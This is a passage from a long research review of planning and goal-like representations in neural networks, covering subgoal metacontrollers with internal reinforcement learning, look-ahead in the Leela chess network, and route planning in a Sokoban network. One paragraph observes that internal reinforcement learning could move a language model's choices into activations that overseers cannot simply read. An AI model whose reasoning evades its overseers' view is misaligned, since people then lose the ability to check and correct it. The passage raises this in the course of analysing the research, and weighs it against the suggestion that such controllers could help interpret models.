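But its own choice was a guess, and the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues write this as

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

where "do" marks an action that the model took itself. Their remedy is to update on what the model observes but not on what it chose. The model guesses where the prize is, acts as the expert would if the guess were right, and learns only from what turns out to be in the box.

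The warning also applies to models that are given a desired outcome and choose actions to match it, as Decision Transformer does. Suppose a game offers either a sure payment of 1 or a gamble that pays 10 one time in 20 and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the training data who received 10 had gambled, so a model asked for 10 will gamble, as if the request were evidence that the gamble would pay. It will win 0.5 on average, half the sure payment. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem shrinks when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden facts.

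A network that predicts grid agents could pick up an apparent goal through the same mistake. If it acts on its own, it may step east by chance. Its next input then shows an agent that has moved east, which is evidence that the agent's goal is red, so the network becomes more likely to step east again. After a few steps it may be heading steadily for red, although nobody chose red. This would be harmless in an agent with no task, but not in one meant to find out which cell its user wanted.

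### The grid world and the ant

Kobayashi and colleagues' grid world is a 7 × 7 board with four walls and eight coloured cells, all placed at random. An agent moves one cell at a time and has to step on certain colours in a set order. The attempt ends in failure if it steps on a wrong colour or takes more than 100 moves. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair is one subgoal. Each of the 16 training tasks is a sequence of three pairs.

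In the second world, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant walks on a 4 × 4 board with four colours and one wall. Each subgoal is a single colour. To reach that colour, the ant must set the turning force at eight joints at every time step, for up to 500 steps. The network that predicts the ant is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network, so only the grid-world results apply directly to transformers.

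For the grid world, a conventional algorithm computed the shortest routes and generated the demonstrations. For the ant, Kobayashi and colleagues first trained an expert by reinforcement learning. They recorded only observations and actions, leaving out rewards, task names and subgoals, and trained the networks to minimise

loss = Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) − λ · ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ) ]

Here oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action. The first term penalises poor predictions of the agent's next action. The second, weighted by λ, penalises poor predictions of what the agent will see next. A small λ helped in the grid world, and some networks trained with λ close to zero failed to develop usable subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this failure is specific to their environment.

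The grid-world transformer has six layers and vectors of 256 numbers, which makes it tiny even beside the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues.

### Reading the subgoals and steering with them

Kobayashi and colleagues first trained linear probes to read the agent's current subgoal from the residual stream. In the grid world, the probes' accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common subgoals. As the agent took more steps towards a subgoal, the probes assigned the correct one a higher probability, as in the Bayesian example.

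The probes had to predict the subgoal at every step, including those at which the agent had not yet revealed where it was going, so an accuracy of 50% is better than it may look. The low accuracy in the early layers suggests that the subgoal is not obvious from the current picture of the board, and that the network computes it over successive layers.

The next experiment tested whether the network could use this information to act. For each subgoal g, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a controller, a matrix U_g that changes the residual stream at one layer:

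e ← e + U_g · e

where e is the vector of activations at the current step. They kept the original network's parameters fixed and trained only the controllers, on demonstrations labelled with the true subgoals. While a controller is on, it applies the same matrix at every step.

They then gave the network a task with six pairs of colours, twice as many as in any training task. None of the five transitions between consecutive pairs occurred in the 16 training tasks. The ant's test had four colours instead of the three in its training tasks, and all three transitions were new. Both networks completed these tasks at a high rate when the controllers were switched on in the right order.

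A fixed matrix cannot contain a route, because the walls and colours are in different places each time. The controller therefore supplies something close to "go to this subgoal", and the network works out moves that suit the layout. This shows that the network can use a subgoal to choose a whole series of moves, which the probes alone could not show.

Steering worked best when the controller acted near the middle of the network, although probes could still detect the subgoal near the output. By the last layers, the network has presumably computed most of its next action, so changing the subgoal there comes too late. The layers after the middle appear to turn subgoals into single actions, much as in the hypothetical transformer described earlier.

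Longer pretraining generally produced subgoals that were easier to steer with. The result also held when the agents in the demonstrations sometimes moved at random. Human writing is full of mistakes and digressions, so we could learn little about language models from a method that needed perfect demonstrations.

### Finding the subgoals without labels

So far, people had specified the subgoals and when to switch between them. Kobayashi and colleagues built a metacontroller, a second network that learns both the subgoals and the switching times from unlabelled demonstrations. It reads the first network's residual stream and outputs a candidate code of eight numbers that represents what the agent is trying to do. Another part of the metacontroller converts the code into a controller matrix like those above.

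A switch decides whether to keep the old code or adopt the new one:

zₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · zₜ₋₁

Here zₜ₋₁ is the code used at the previous step, z̃ₜ is the proposed new code and βₜ is a number between 0 and 1. If βₜ is 0, the old code stays in use and the agent continues towards the same subgoal. If βₜ is 1, the new code replaces the old one. Values in between mix the two codes.

During training, the part that proposes codes can see the whole demonstration, including the future. It needs to, because an agent's early steps often fit several destinations. To stop it from simply passing along every future action, the training loss charges for information:

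loss = Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ) + α · D_KL(proposed codes ‖ standard normal distribution) ]

The D_KL term measures how far the distribution of proposed codes departs from a fixed bell curve, and α sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. With a suitable α, training favors sending one useful message, such as "go to blue", and using it until the agent arrives.

The metacontroller learned to keep its switch close to 0 for long stretches and to raise it close to 1 when the agent moved on to a new subgoal, although nothing in the loss directly penalised frequent switching. In both worlds, the switches matched the true boundaries between subgoals almost perfectly.

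The codes were less reliable than the timing. In one test, Kobayashi and colleagues took codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain colour and inserted them at step 30 of a new attempt on a different board. The ant then reached the intended colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. In another test, they used a code to try to send the ant from one colour to a second that had never followed it in training, and success rose from 10% to 24%. Both improvements show that a code keeps its meaning in new situations, but most attempts still failed. The codes came from noisy random samples, which may explain some of the failures.

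The first network learned the subgoals even from agents that sometimes moved at random, but the metacontroller needed cleaner demonstrations to find them. It compressed behaviour into subgoals better as the demonstrations came closer to perfect. This could make the method hard to apply to ordinary text.

### Frozen and co-trained networks

The subgoals might have come from the metacontroller instead of the first network. To check, Kobayashi and colleagues compared standard training, in which they froze the first network after pretraining and trained only the metacontroller, with co-training, in which they trained both networks together. The co-trained grid-world networks started from random parameters, while the ant's first network started from its pretrained ones.

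For each version, the experiments varied the penalty α and measured how much information the codes carried and how well the actions were predicted. With a frozen network, a little more information made the predictions much better at one point, and at that point the switches lined up with the subgoals. This pattern disappeared in the co-trained version, where the metacontroller switched only once, at the beginning, for most values of α.

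A likely reason is that the first network, when free to change, can learn to unpack a single opening message into the whole sequence of actions. A frozen network can't learn this, so the metacontroller has to use what the network can already do. If the network can already "go to blue", using that ability is the easiest solution.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that pretraining built a representation that fits the subgoals. The comparison supports this conclusion, as does the finding that longer pretraining made steering easier. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of freezing. Testing a frozen network with random parameters would help, because a metacontroller that found subgoals there would have to be creating them itself.

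### Reinforcement learning on internal actions

In the last experiment, the agent used the subgoals to learn the longer tasks by trial and error. It wasn't told the order in which to visit the colours, and it received a reward of 1 if it visited every colour in the right order and 0 otherwise.

Kobayashi and colleagues first tried the usual approach, which developers also apply to language models. The pretrained network produces many attempts, choosing each action at random from its own predictions, and training strengthens the actions in attempts that did better than average. The strength of the update for an attempt τ is

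A(τ) = (R(τ) − R̄) / (σ + δ)

where R(τ) is its reward, R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0, every A(τ) is 0, and the network learns nothing.

The pretrained network had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the task on any attempt. At that rate, more than a third of runs of a million attempts would produce no successes. The network reproduced sequences of actions it had seen in training but didn't try new combinations of subgoals.

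In the alternative, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, the agent chooses codes instead of moves. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that has access to the future with a small new network that has access only to the past, and trained only that network. The new network picks a code, the first network moves the agent towards the corresponding subgoal, and the new network picks another code only when the switch signals.

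This greatly reduces the number of possibilities. If each code stood for exactly one of the four pairs, random choices would complete the six-pair task about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. The real codes don't match the pairs this exactly, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why choosing subgoals instead of individual moves can make an almost impossible task learnable.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both worlds, over 30 runs that used ten different pretrained networks. Every rival method failed to learn within a million attempts. (Kobayashi and colleagues scaled the ant's results to its expert, which succeeds only 70% of the time, so a perfect score for the ant would still mean failing in three attempts out of ten.)

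One of the versions that failed in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments had to choose a new code at every time step. It succeeded fairly often at the start, because changing internal codes explores better than changing single moves, but it didn't improve, so occasional successes were not enough. It is harder to tell which choices mattered when a success follows a hundred of them than when it follows six. A calculation for a simplified case supports this explanation, showing that the noise in the usual training signal grows with the number of time steps, while the noise in the internal one does not.

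The comparison somewhat favours internal reinforcement learning over ordinary training, because it benefited from an extra stage of training on demonstrations. But the co-trained metacontroller and CompILE, an older method for splitting demonstrations into segments, had similar extra training and failed too. The all-or-nothing reward also suits a method that works in subgoals. Ordinary training might have made progress if the reward had included a point for each pair of colours.

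### What the predictor did not do

Although the first network was trained only to predict, it learned to represent the subgoals of the agents in its training data and to act on them. Kobayashi and colleagues cite this, along with earlier findings about a Sokoban-playing network and language models that write rhymes, as evidence that such models can form plans and abstractions that last over time. This evidence is strong for abstractions but weaker for planning, because planning requires comparing outcomes.

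None of the experiments shows the first network comparing subgoals. The probes decode an agent's current subgoal, not later ones. People chose the order of subgoals in the steering experiments, and the added network chose it in the last experiment. Finding a route around the walls to a single subgoal might involve some look-ahead, but the network was trained on many shortest routes, so amortised planning would explain the result equally well.

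Even the added network may not have planned. The grid world has only one long test task, and its order of colours never changes. An agent can solve it by memorising a fixed list of six subgoals and leaving the rest to the first network, without needing to consider where other choices would lead. A test that gave a new order in the input each time would be a better way to tell whether the network plans.

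The tasks also suit the method. Their designers built them from a handful of subgoals that recur in every combination. The agents always finish one subgoal before starting the next, whereas people writing an essay pursue several aims at once and abandon some halfway. Kobayashi and colleagues say that the controlled setting is a reason for caution, and that larger models and tasks still need testing.

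The first network shows no sign of a goal of its own and heads for whichever colour its controller or recent history indicates. The important finding for the argument about dangerous agency is that learning to predict gave the network subgoals that later training could select and combine. Rewarding only one final result then produced much longer goal-directed behaviour than any in the demonstrations. In a language model, the same method would also move choices from the text into activations, where overseers could not simply read them.

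But the metacontroller might also help overseers. Its switch marks when the network changes what it is doing, and its codes can be matched to particular subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest using such controllers to interpret and steer larger models.

### Related work in 2026

Few attempts to repeat the experiment have been published. The notes to *metacontroller-pytorch*, an open-source version of the method on PyPI, credit a contributor with reproducing the division of behaviour into subgoals in BabyAI, a different grid world. They give no figures and don't mention a replication of the reinforcement-learning result. No direct test on a large language model seems to have appeared by October 2026, but several groups have tried related ideas.

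In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting internal states in language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence in a chain of thought and fitted a statistical model in which a hidden state governs how the activations change from one sentence to the next. They compared four ordinary models with versions trained further for reasoning.

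In all four pairs, the reasoning model moved between states less randomly than its counterpart. The states corresponded to stages of reasoning, not to goals in the world. The title's claim of persistence is less well supported. The probability of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in a Llama model and from 0.74 to 0.79 in the largest pair, but hardly changed in the other two.

Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens such states because it rewards whole chains of reasoning, while next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for staying in one state over time. The grid-world experiment counts against the idea that next-token prediction never does this, because a network predicts better by keeping track of a goal when the agents in its data keep that goal for many steps. Ordinary text may contain fewer long stretches in which one hidden goal explains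 the next word.

*Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) comes closer to Kobayashi and colleagues' method. It trains a component to choose among a set of codes, each of which steers a language model by changing its residual stream. In six-digit arithmetic, individual codes came to handle different parts of the calculation. But the codes develop during this later training, so they don't show that the language model had already learned to divide the calculation this way.

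There is some evidence that exploring with units larger than tokens helps language models too. In programming tests, *LaDi-RL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning that varies single tokens with a method that varies an internal representation of a whole line of reasoning. On a measure of how much solutions differ in meaning, the token-level methods scored 0.18 to 0.22, below the original model's 0.29, while the internal method scored up to 0.52. The loss of variety under token-level training resembles the grid-world network's tendency to repeat familiar sequences.

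Language-model agents can also get many of the benefits of subgoals by writing them out as text. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent writes a subgoal and keeps it for several actions, such as calls to a search tool, before writing the next. This has the same structure as the metacontroller's switching equation, but anyone who reads the output can see the agent's stated subgoal.

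## A chess transformer that represents its later moves

The probes in Kobayashi and colleagues' grid world read only the current subgoal. Chess is a good place to look for representations of later steps, because a first move often makes sense only given a later one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that chooses its next move in a single forward pass. They found that in some positions the transformer also represents the move it will make on the turn after that. Damaging this representation makes it less likely to find the right first move.

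The transformer comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. A slightly smaller version of the network, also without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

### Learning from a planner's output

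Leela's full program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game one after another. The network guides the search with a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates who will win from each position the search reaches. The search visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with good values. The program then plays the move with the most visits.

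Training pushes the policy to match those visits:

loss = −Σₐ (N(a) / N) · ln p(a | s)

Here N(a) is the number of times the search visited move a in position s, N is the total number of visits, and p is the policy's probability. If the search makes 600 of its 800 visits to a knight sacrifice, the network learns to give that sacrifice a probability of 0.75, even if the move looks bad at first. The version Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

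Every training target is therefore a planner's output. Human writing also contains traces of planning, but they are mixed with much else, so look-ahead in Leela is only weak evidence that predicting text would produce it. The network could also reduce this loss without looking ahead, by learning which arrangements of pieces tend to go with successful sacrifices.

Leela's design makes it possible to check whether the network represents its later moves. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Every square can receive information from every other, unlike the tokens in a language model. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about a move on the squares involved in it, and this was true mainly of the square where the piece lands.

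### Following a knight sacrifice through the layers

In one of their puzzles, White has a single winning move. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the solution has three:

1. White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can capture it.
2. Black captures the knight with the pawn, which is the only reply.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

After the second move White is simply a knight down. A network that looks ahead should therefore hold some information about h4 while choosing the move to g6.

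Jenner and colleagues searched for this information with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where the knight move no longer worked, then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the second run into the first. If the probability of the right move fell, that square held information the network needed at that layer. To avoid alterations that any simple rule would detect, they chose ones that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters.

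In this puzzle, the altered square was h6. Patching had its largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in a middle layer and at g6 in a late layer. The alteration thus seems to have affected the network's representation of the rook's future square before it affected the choice of the knight move.

The same pattern held on average over all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds:

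log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the right first move. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle. Even these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

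If information about h4 influences the move to g6, some part of the network must pass it from one square to the other. Each layer of Leela has 24 attention heads, which work in parallel and each compute their own weights for passing information between squares. One head in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one for passing information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles (a drop of 1.5 takes 50% to 18%). Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

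Other heads may compute what a future move achieves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. A rook head, for example, could compute which squares a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked information leaving the landing square of the third move, but only in heads that matched the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. They ran this test only on puzzles that continued after the third move, so that the move still had consequences to compute.

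They also trained a probe to read the third move directly. Given the landing square t₁ of the first move, it scores each square y as a possible landing square for the third:

score(y) = (U · h_y) · (V · h_t₁) + c

where h is the vector of activations on a square, and U, V and c are learned. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from. On puzzles held back from its training, the probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random parameters it reached only 15%, so the probe was not doing most of the work itself.

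### What the choice of puzzles does to the result

Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was predictable.

This is a sensible way to find look-ahead if it exists, but it cannot show how often Leela uses it. The 92% figure applies only to positions that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play. In an ordinary position with several reasonable plans, a probe may have no definite third move to find.

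The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were generally much weaker when the reply landed on a different square. In those puzzles, zeroing the special weight in layer 12 had less effect than zeroing the head's other weights. At least part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

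Jenner and colleagues set their thresholds by looking at puzzles, not at their experimental results, so they did not tune the selection to produce the effect. They present the finding as proof that look-ahead can arise in a network that nobody built to demonstrate it. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they don't claim to have found search, which would require comparing several lines.

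### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the same network looks further ahead, to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Seven moves is therefore probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

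The head in layer 12 handles these later moves too. Its behaviour depends more on the pattern of landing squares than on how far ahead the moves are. For example, it responds strongly when the player moves a piece, the opponent captures it on its new square, and the player then moves to a different square, whether these are moves one to three or three to five. This suggests that the network learned one mechanism it can apply at several distances, although some types of puzzle don't fit the rule.

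Cruz also tested whether the network compares alternative lines. The test required positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave a high probability to a particular continuation after each. Only about 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

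Each candidate's support therefore depends partly on where it leads, which is closer to a comparison of outcomes than anything in the grid-world experiments. But the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so weakening one candidate strengthens the others. The head in layer 12 also appears to process the two lines separately. The network could be recognising two familiar tactics at once and scoring each separately, without working through one line and rejecting it for the other. The effects were small, and Cruz reports results for four types of puzzle, with only 36 to 111 examples of each.

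### Winning moves that the last layers discard

Leela's network sometimes finds a forced checkmate but doesn't play it, though a planner should. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) discovered this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading the network's top-ranked move after every layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and converted what remained into move probabilities. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer, but the network's final output was a different move.

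They called these "forgotten puzzles". Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In about two-thirds of cases, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check.

The look-ahead still worked. The probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and the special weight in layer 12 still affected the probability of the right move. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the winning move first just before the last feed-forward step, so that step caused most of the failures.

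Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten moves to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The modified network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The explanation is plausible, but the modified network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive would help it solve many of them whatever had caused the original failures.

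When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the training target did not cause the network's mistakes. The network was probably never trained on these positions, and applied a preference for safety that is useful in ordinary games.

Look-ahead is one influence on Leela's choice of move, and other learned preferences can outweigh it. Someone judging the network's abilities by its moves alone would therefore probably think it had not detected the checkmate, while someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would expect it to play the winning move.

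### A comparison with the Stockfish-trained network

The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues also learned from search results, in its case Stockfish's. Its largest version has more than twice as many parameters as Leela's network and needs a forward pass for every legal move, while Leela's policy scores all the moves in a single pass.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the two on Lichess, mostly against computers. Their own network's rating there was much lower than its 2895 against humans.

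| Program | Rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy, no search | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations per move | 2620 | 99.6% |

Search still adds almost 400 rating points to Leela, so the network has not learned to find everything that search can. Because the two networks are similarly strong, Jenner and colleagues suggested that the Stockfish-trained one may also look ahead internally, but similar ratings cannot establish this.

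The failures that Ruoss and colleagues report are more informative. In a won position, several moves may all have an estimated win rate close to 100%. The network cannot distinguish a checkmate in three from one in five, and it has no record of its earlier moves, so it may begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and occasionally fail to win. To prevent this, the program uses Stockfish to choose the move when the five best moves all score above 99%. It also needs a separate check for draws by repetition, because the network has no record of earlier positions. In most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

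The version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied also takes only the current position as input. Any plan it forms lasts for one forward pass, so it works out its line again on every turn. It favours winning because its training targets came from a search that favoured winning, and nothing in these studies suggests that it has a goal beyond the position on the board.

### Search or amortised planning

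Amortised planning could explain much of what these studies found. After training on a vast number of searched positions, the network might recognise the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as a single familiar tactic, and its representation of the third move could be part of that pattern. Cruz says the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

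The heads that follow the movement of pieces and the mechanism that works at several distances are better explained by some general procedure than by a list of memorised tactics. The results on the opponent's reply are harder to reconcile with search. Probes can read the reply from the activations, but neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that patching its landing square had much direct effect when that square differed from those of the player's own moves. A search that ignored replies would be nearly useless in chess. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Both explanations are possible, and if either is right, these puzzles are poorly suited to testing for search.

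The evidence best supports an intermediate view, in which the network sometimes uses a learned procedure in sharp positions to follow a promising line for a few moves and uses the result to help choose the first move. This is real look-ahead, but the network also relies on many stored patterns, and nobody has shown it rejecting a line because of what it found at the end. Nor has anyone reconstructed the whole procedure, as researchers have for a network that plays Sokoban.

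A better test would use pairs of positions that differ only in whether the opponent has a hidden defence. If the network searches, its middle layers should represent the tempting line, then the defence, and then a different first move. Removing the defence from the activations should bring back the tempting move. Researchers could also replace the representation of the third move with that of another move, rather than damaging it, and check whether the first move changes accordingly.

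Testing on unfamiliar positions would help as well, since stored patterns should fail there sooner than a general procedure. A small version of the Stockfish-trained network, with 9 million parameters, fell from a rating of 2054 to 1539 when it played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. This suggests that the network relies heavily on familiar patterns, at least at that size. Cruz built positions by hand in which Leela could force checkmate in two different ways, a situation absent from the Lichess puzzles, and Leela sometimes chose neither. But the forgotten puzzles show that a missed checkmate doesn't prove the network failed to look ahead, so these tests need to examine the activations as well as the moves.

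## A Sokoban network whose planning algorithm was reconstructed

Researchers have worked out much of the planning algorithm inside a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one move to the next, and convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every square of the board. It is not a transformer, and it learned by reinforcement learning rather than by predicting the next item in a sequence. But researchers understand its planning much better than that of Leela's chess network, and have identified the filters that extend a route, abandon it or choose between two routes.

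### Why Sokoban rewards planning

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. Even a push that brings one box closer to its target may block the way for another. Players therefore do better if they plan a series of pushes before starting.

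The training levels have four boxes and an open area of at most 8 × 8 squares. In the version used by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the total reward for a level is

R = 10 · solved + (boxes pushed onto targets − boxes pushed off targets) − 0.1 · steps

where "solved" is 1 if every box ends on a target and 0 otherwise. An agent that solves a level in 30 steps without ever pushing a box off a target earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. The reward doesn't mention planning, and the designers gave the network no model of the game's rules.

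### Behaviour that suggested planning

Guez and colleagues introduced the design in 2019. The network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square. It runs all three layers three times before each move, so a move takes nine layers of computation. It keeps the results in memory for the next move.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. Three other designs with a built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%. The most suggestive result came from making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. These "thinking steps" gave the network no new information, but with them it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels.

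Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, later helped to explain the gain in *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024). They report that without the extra steps, the agent sometimes locks itself into an unsolvable position. On levels that the network could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have those steps.

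The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step carries a penalty. Letting it compute for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, the agent stood still more often instead of circling. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to compute, and training seems to have reinforced them for that reason.

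### Reading, watching and changing the plan

These signs might still come from complicated heuristics, so Bush and colleagues looked inside a separately trained network of the same design. They first tested whether linear probes could predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

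Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. It did far better than a probe given the picture of the board, and adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores its plan for each square at that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

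Bush and colleagues then watched the arrows change as the network ran. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious route that didn't work, then a longer one that did. In another, the network changed its planned target for a box. When the agent stood still for five steps, the decoded plan became a steadily better prediction of its later actions. However, the researchers picked the examples of revision by eye, and changes in the decoded plan don't show that the network uses it.

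To test that, they tried to make the agent follow a worse plan. They built levels with a short solution and a long one, and changed the activations g at selected squares:

g ← g + wₖ

Here wₖ is the vector that a probe had learned for answer k. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a single arrow at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Changing the agent's walking route worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. Changing a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

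The single arrow specified only part of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest itself. This is good evidence that the arrows are a plan the agent follows and not a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network.

### Searching from both ends

The network tended to extend the arrows forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. The board below shows why this is efficient. T is the target, # is a wall, and an arrow shows which way to push a box on that square. The box starts on the square with the first arrow, and the squares around it are open so the player can get behind it.

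```
Start          1 update       2 updates
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
. → . . .      . → → . .      . → → → ↓
# # # # .      # # # # ↓      # # # # ↓
# # # # ↓      # # # # ↓      # # # # ↓
# # # # T      # # # # T      # # # # T
```

The solution takes six pushes. At the start, the network has one arrow at the box and one beside the target. Each update adds one arrow to each chain, and the chains meet after two updates. A search from the box alone would need five updates. The same filters run at every square, so the network can extend routes for all four boxes at once.

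This example is simpler than the real search, which also extends routes that lead nowhere. The network needs a way to drop those routes and to choose between two routes that both work.

### How the network stores, extends and compares routes

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced these steps in the network's weights. They presented a later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

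The network's three layers contain 96 channels in total, each a map with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them carry the plan, and called these path channels. A high number for a square in a "box down" channel means the agent will push a box down if one is on that square. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term one.

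The researchers tested whether the plan is stored in the path channels by repeatedly replacing those channels' contents with what the network could compute from the previous picture alone. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

A simplified equation shows how a route grows. For the "right" channel at column x in some row,

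new right(x) = f( a · right(x) + b · right(x − 1) + c · right(x + 1) + turn(x) + board(x) − d · [up(x) + down(x) + left(x)] )

where a, b, c and d are positive weights and f keeps the result within fixed limits. The b term extends a route forward, since a box pushed right from the previous square arrives at this one. The c term extends it backward from the target. The turn term lets a route go round a corner, and the board term adds signals from boxes, targets and walls. The last term makes the four directions compete. (The real network has several such channels for each direction and extra gates that control its memory.)

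The extension filters act as a model of consequences, because they place the next arrow where the push would take the box. They also transmit negative signals when a route is blocked. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the filters for straight lines are stronger than those for turns. It then turned a corner and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative signal, which spread back along the route and weakened it at the junction. The other branch took over and joined the route coming from the box.

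When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the signal near the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned straight through the wall. They repeated this test on moves from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative signal. Making the signal positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative signals in those channels have other uses, such as the competition between directions.

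This competition determines which route the network takes when more than one works. In a level with two equally good routes, both started at similar strength, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

The network plans mainly in terms of boxes. Other channels copy the box routes, shift them to the squares where the player must stand, and add the player's walk to each box. A box route is a modestly abstract plan because it leaves out the player's steps between pushes. But it still lists every push, so it shortens the problem much less than a plan made of a few subgoals would.

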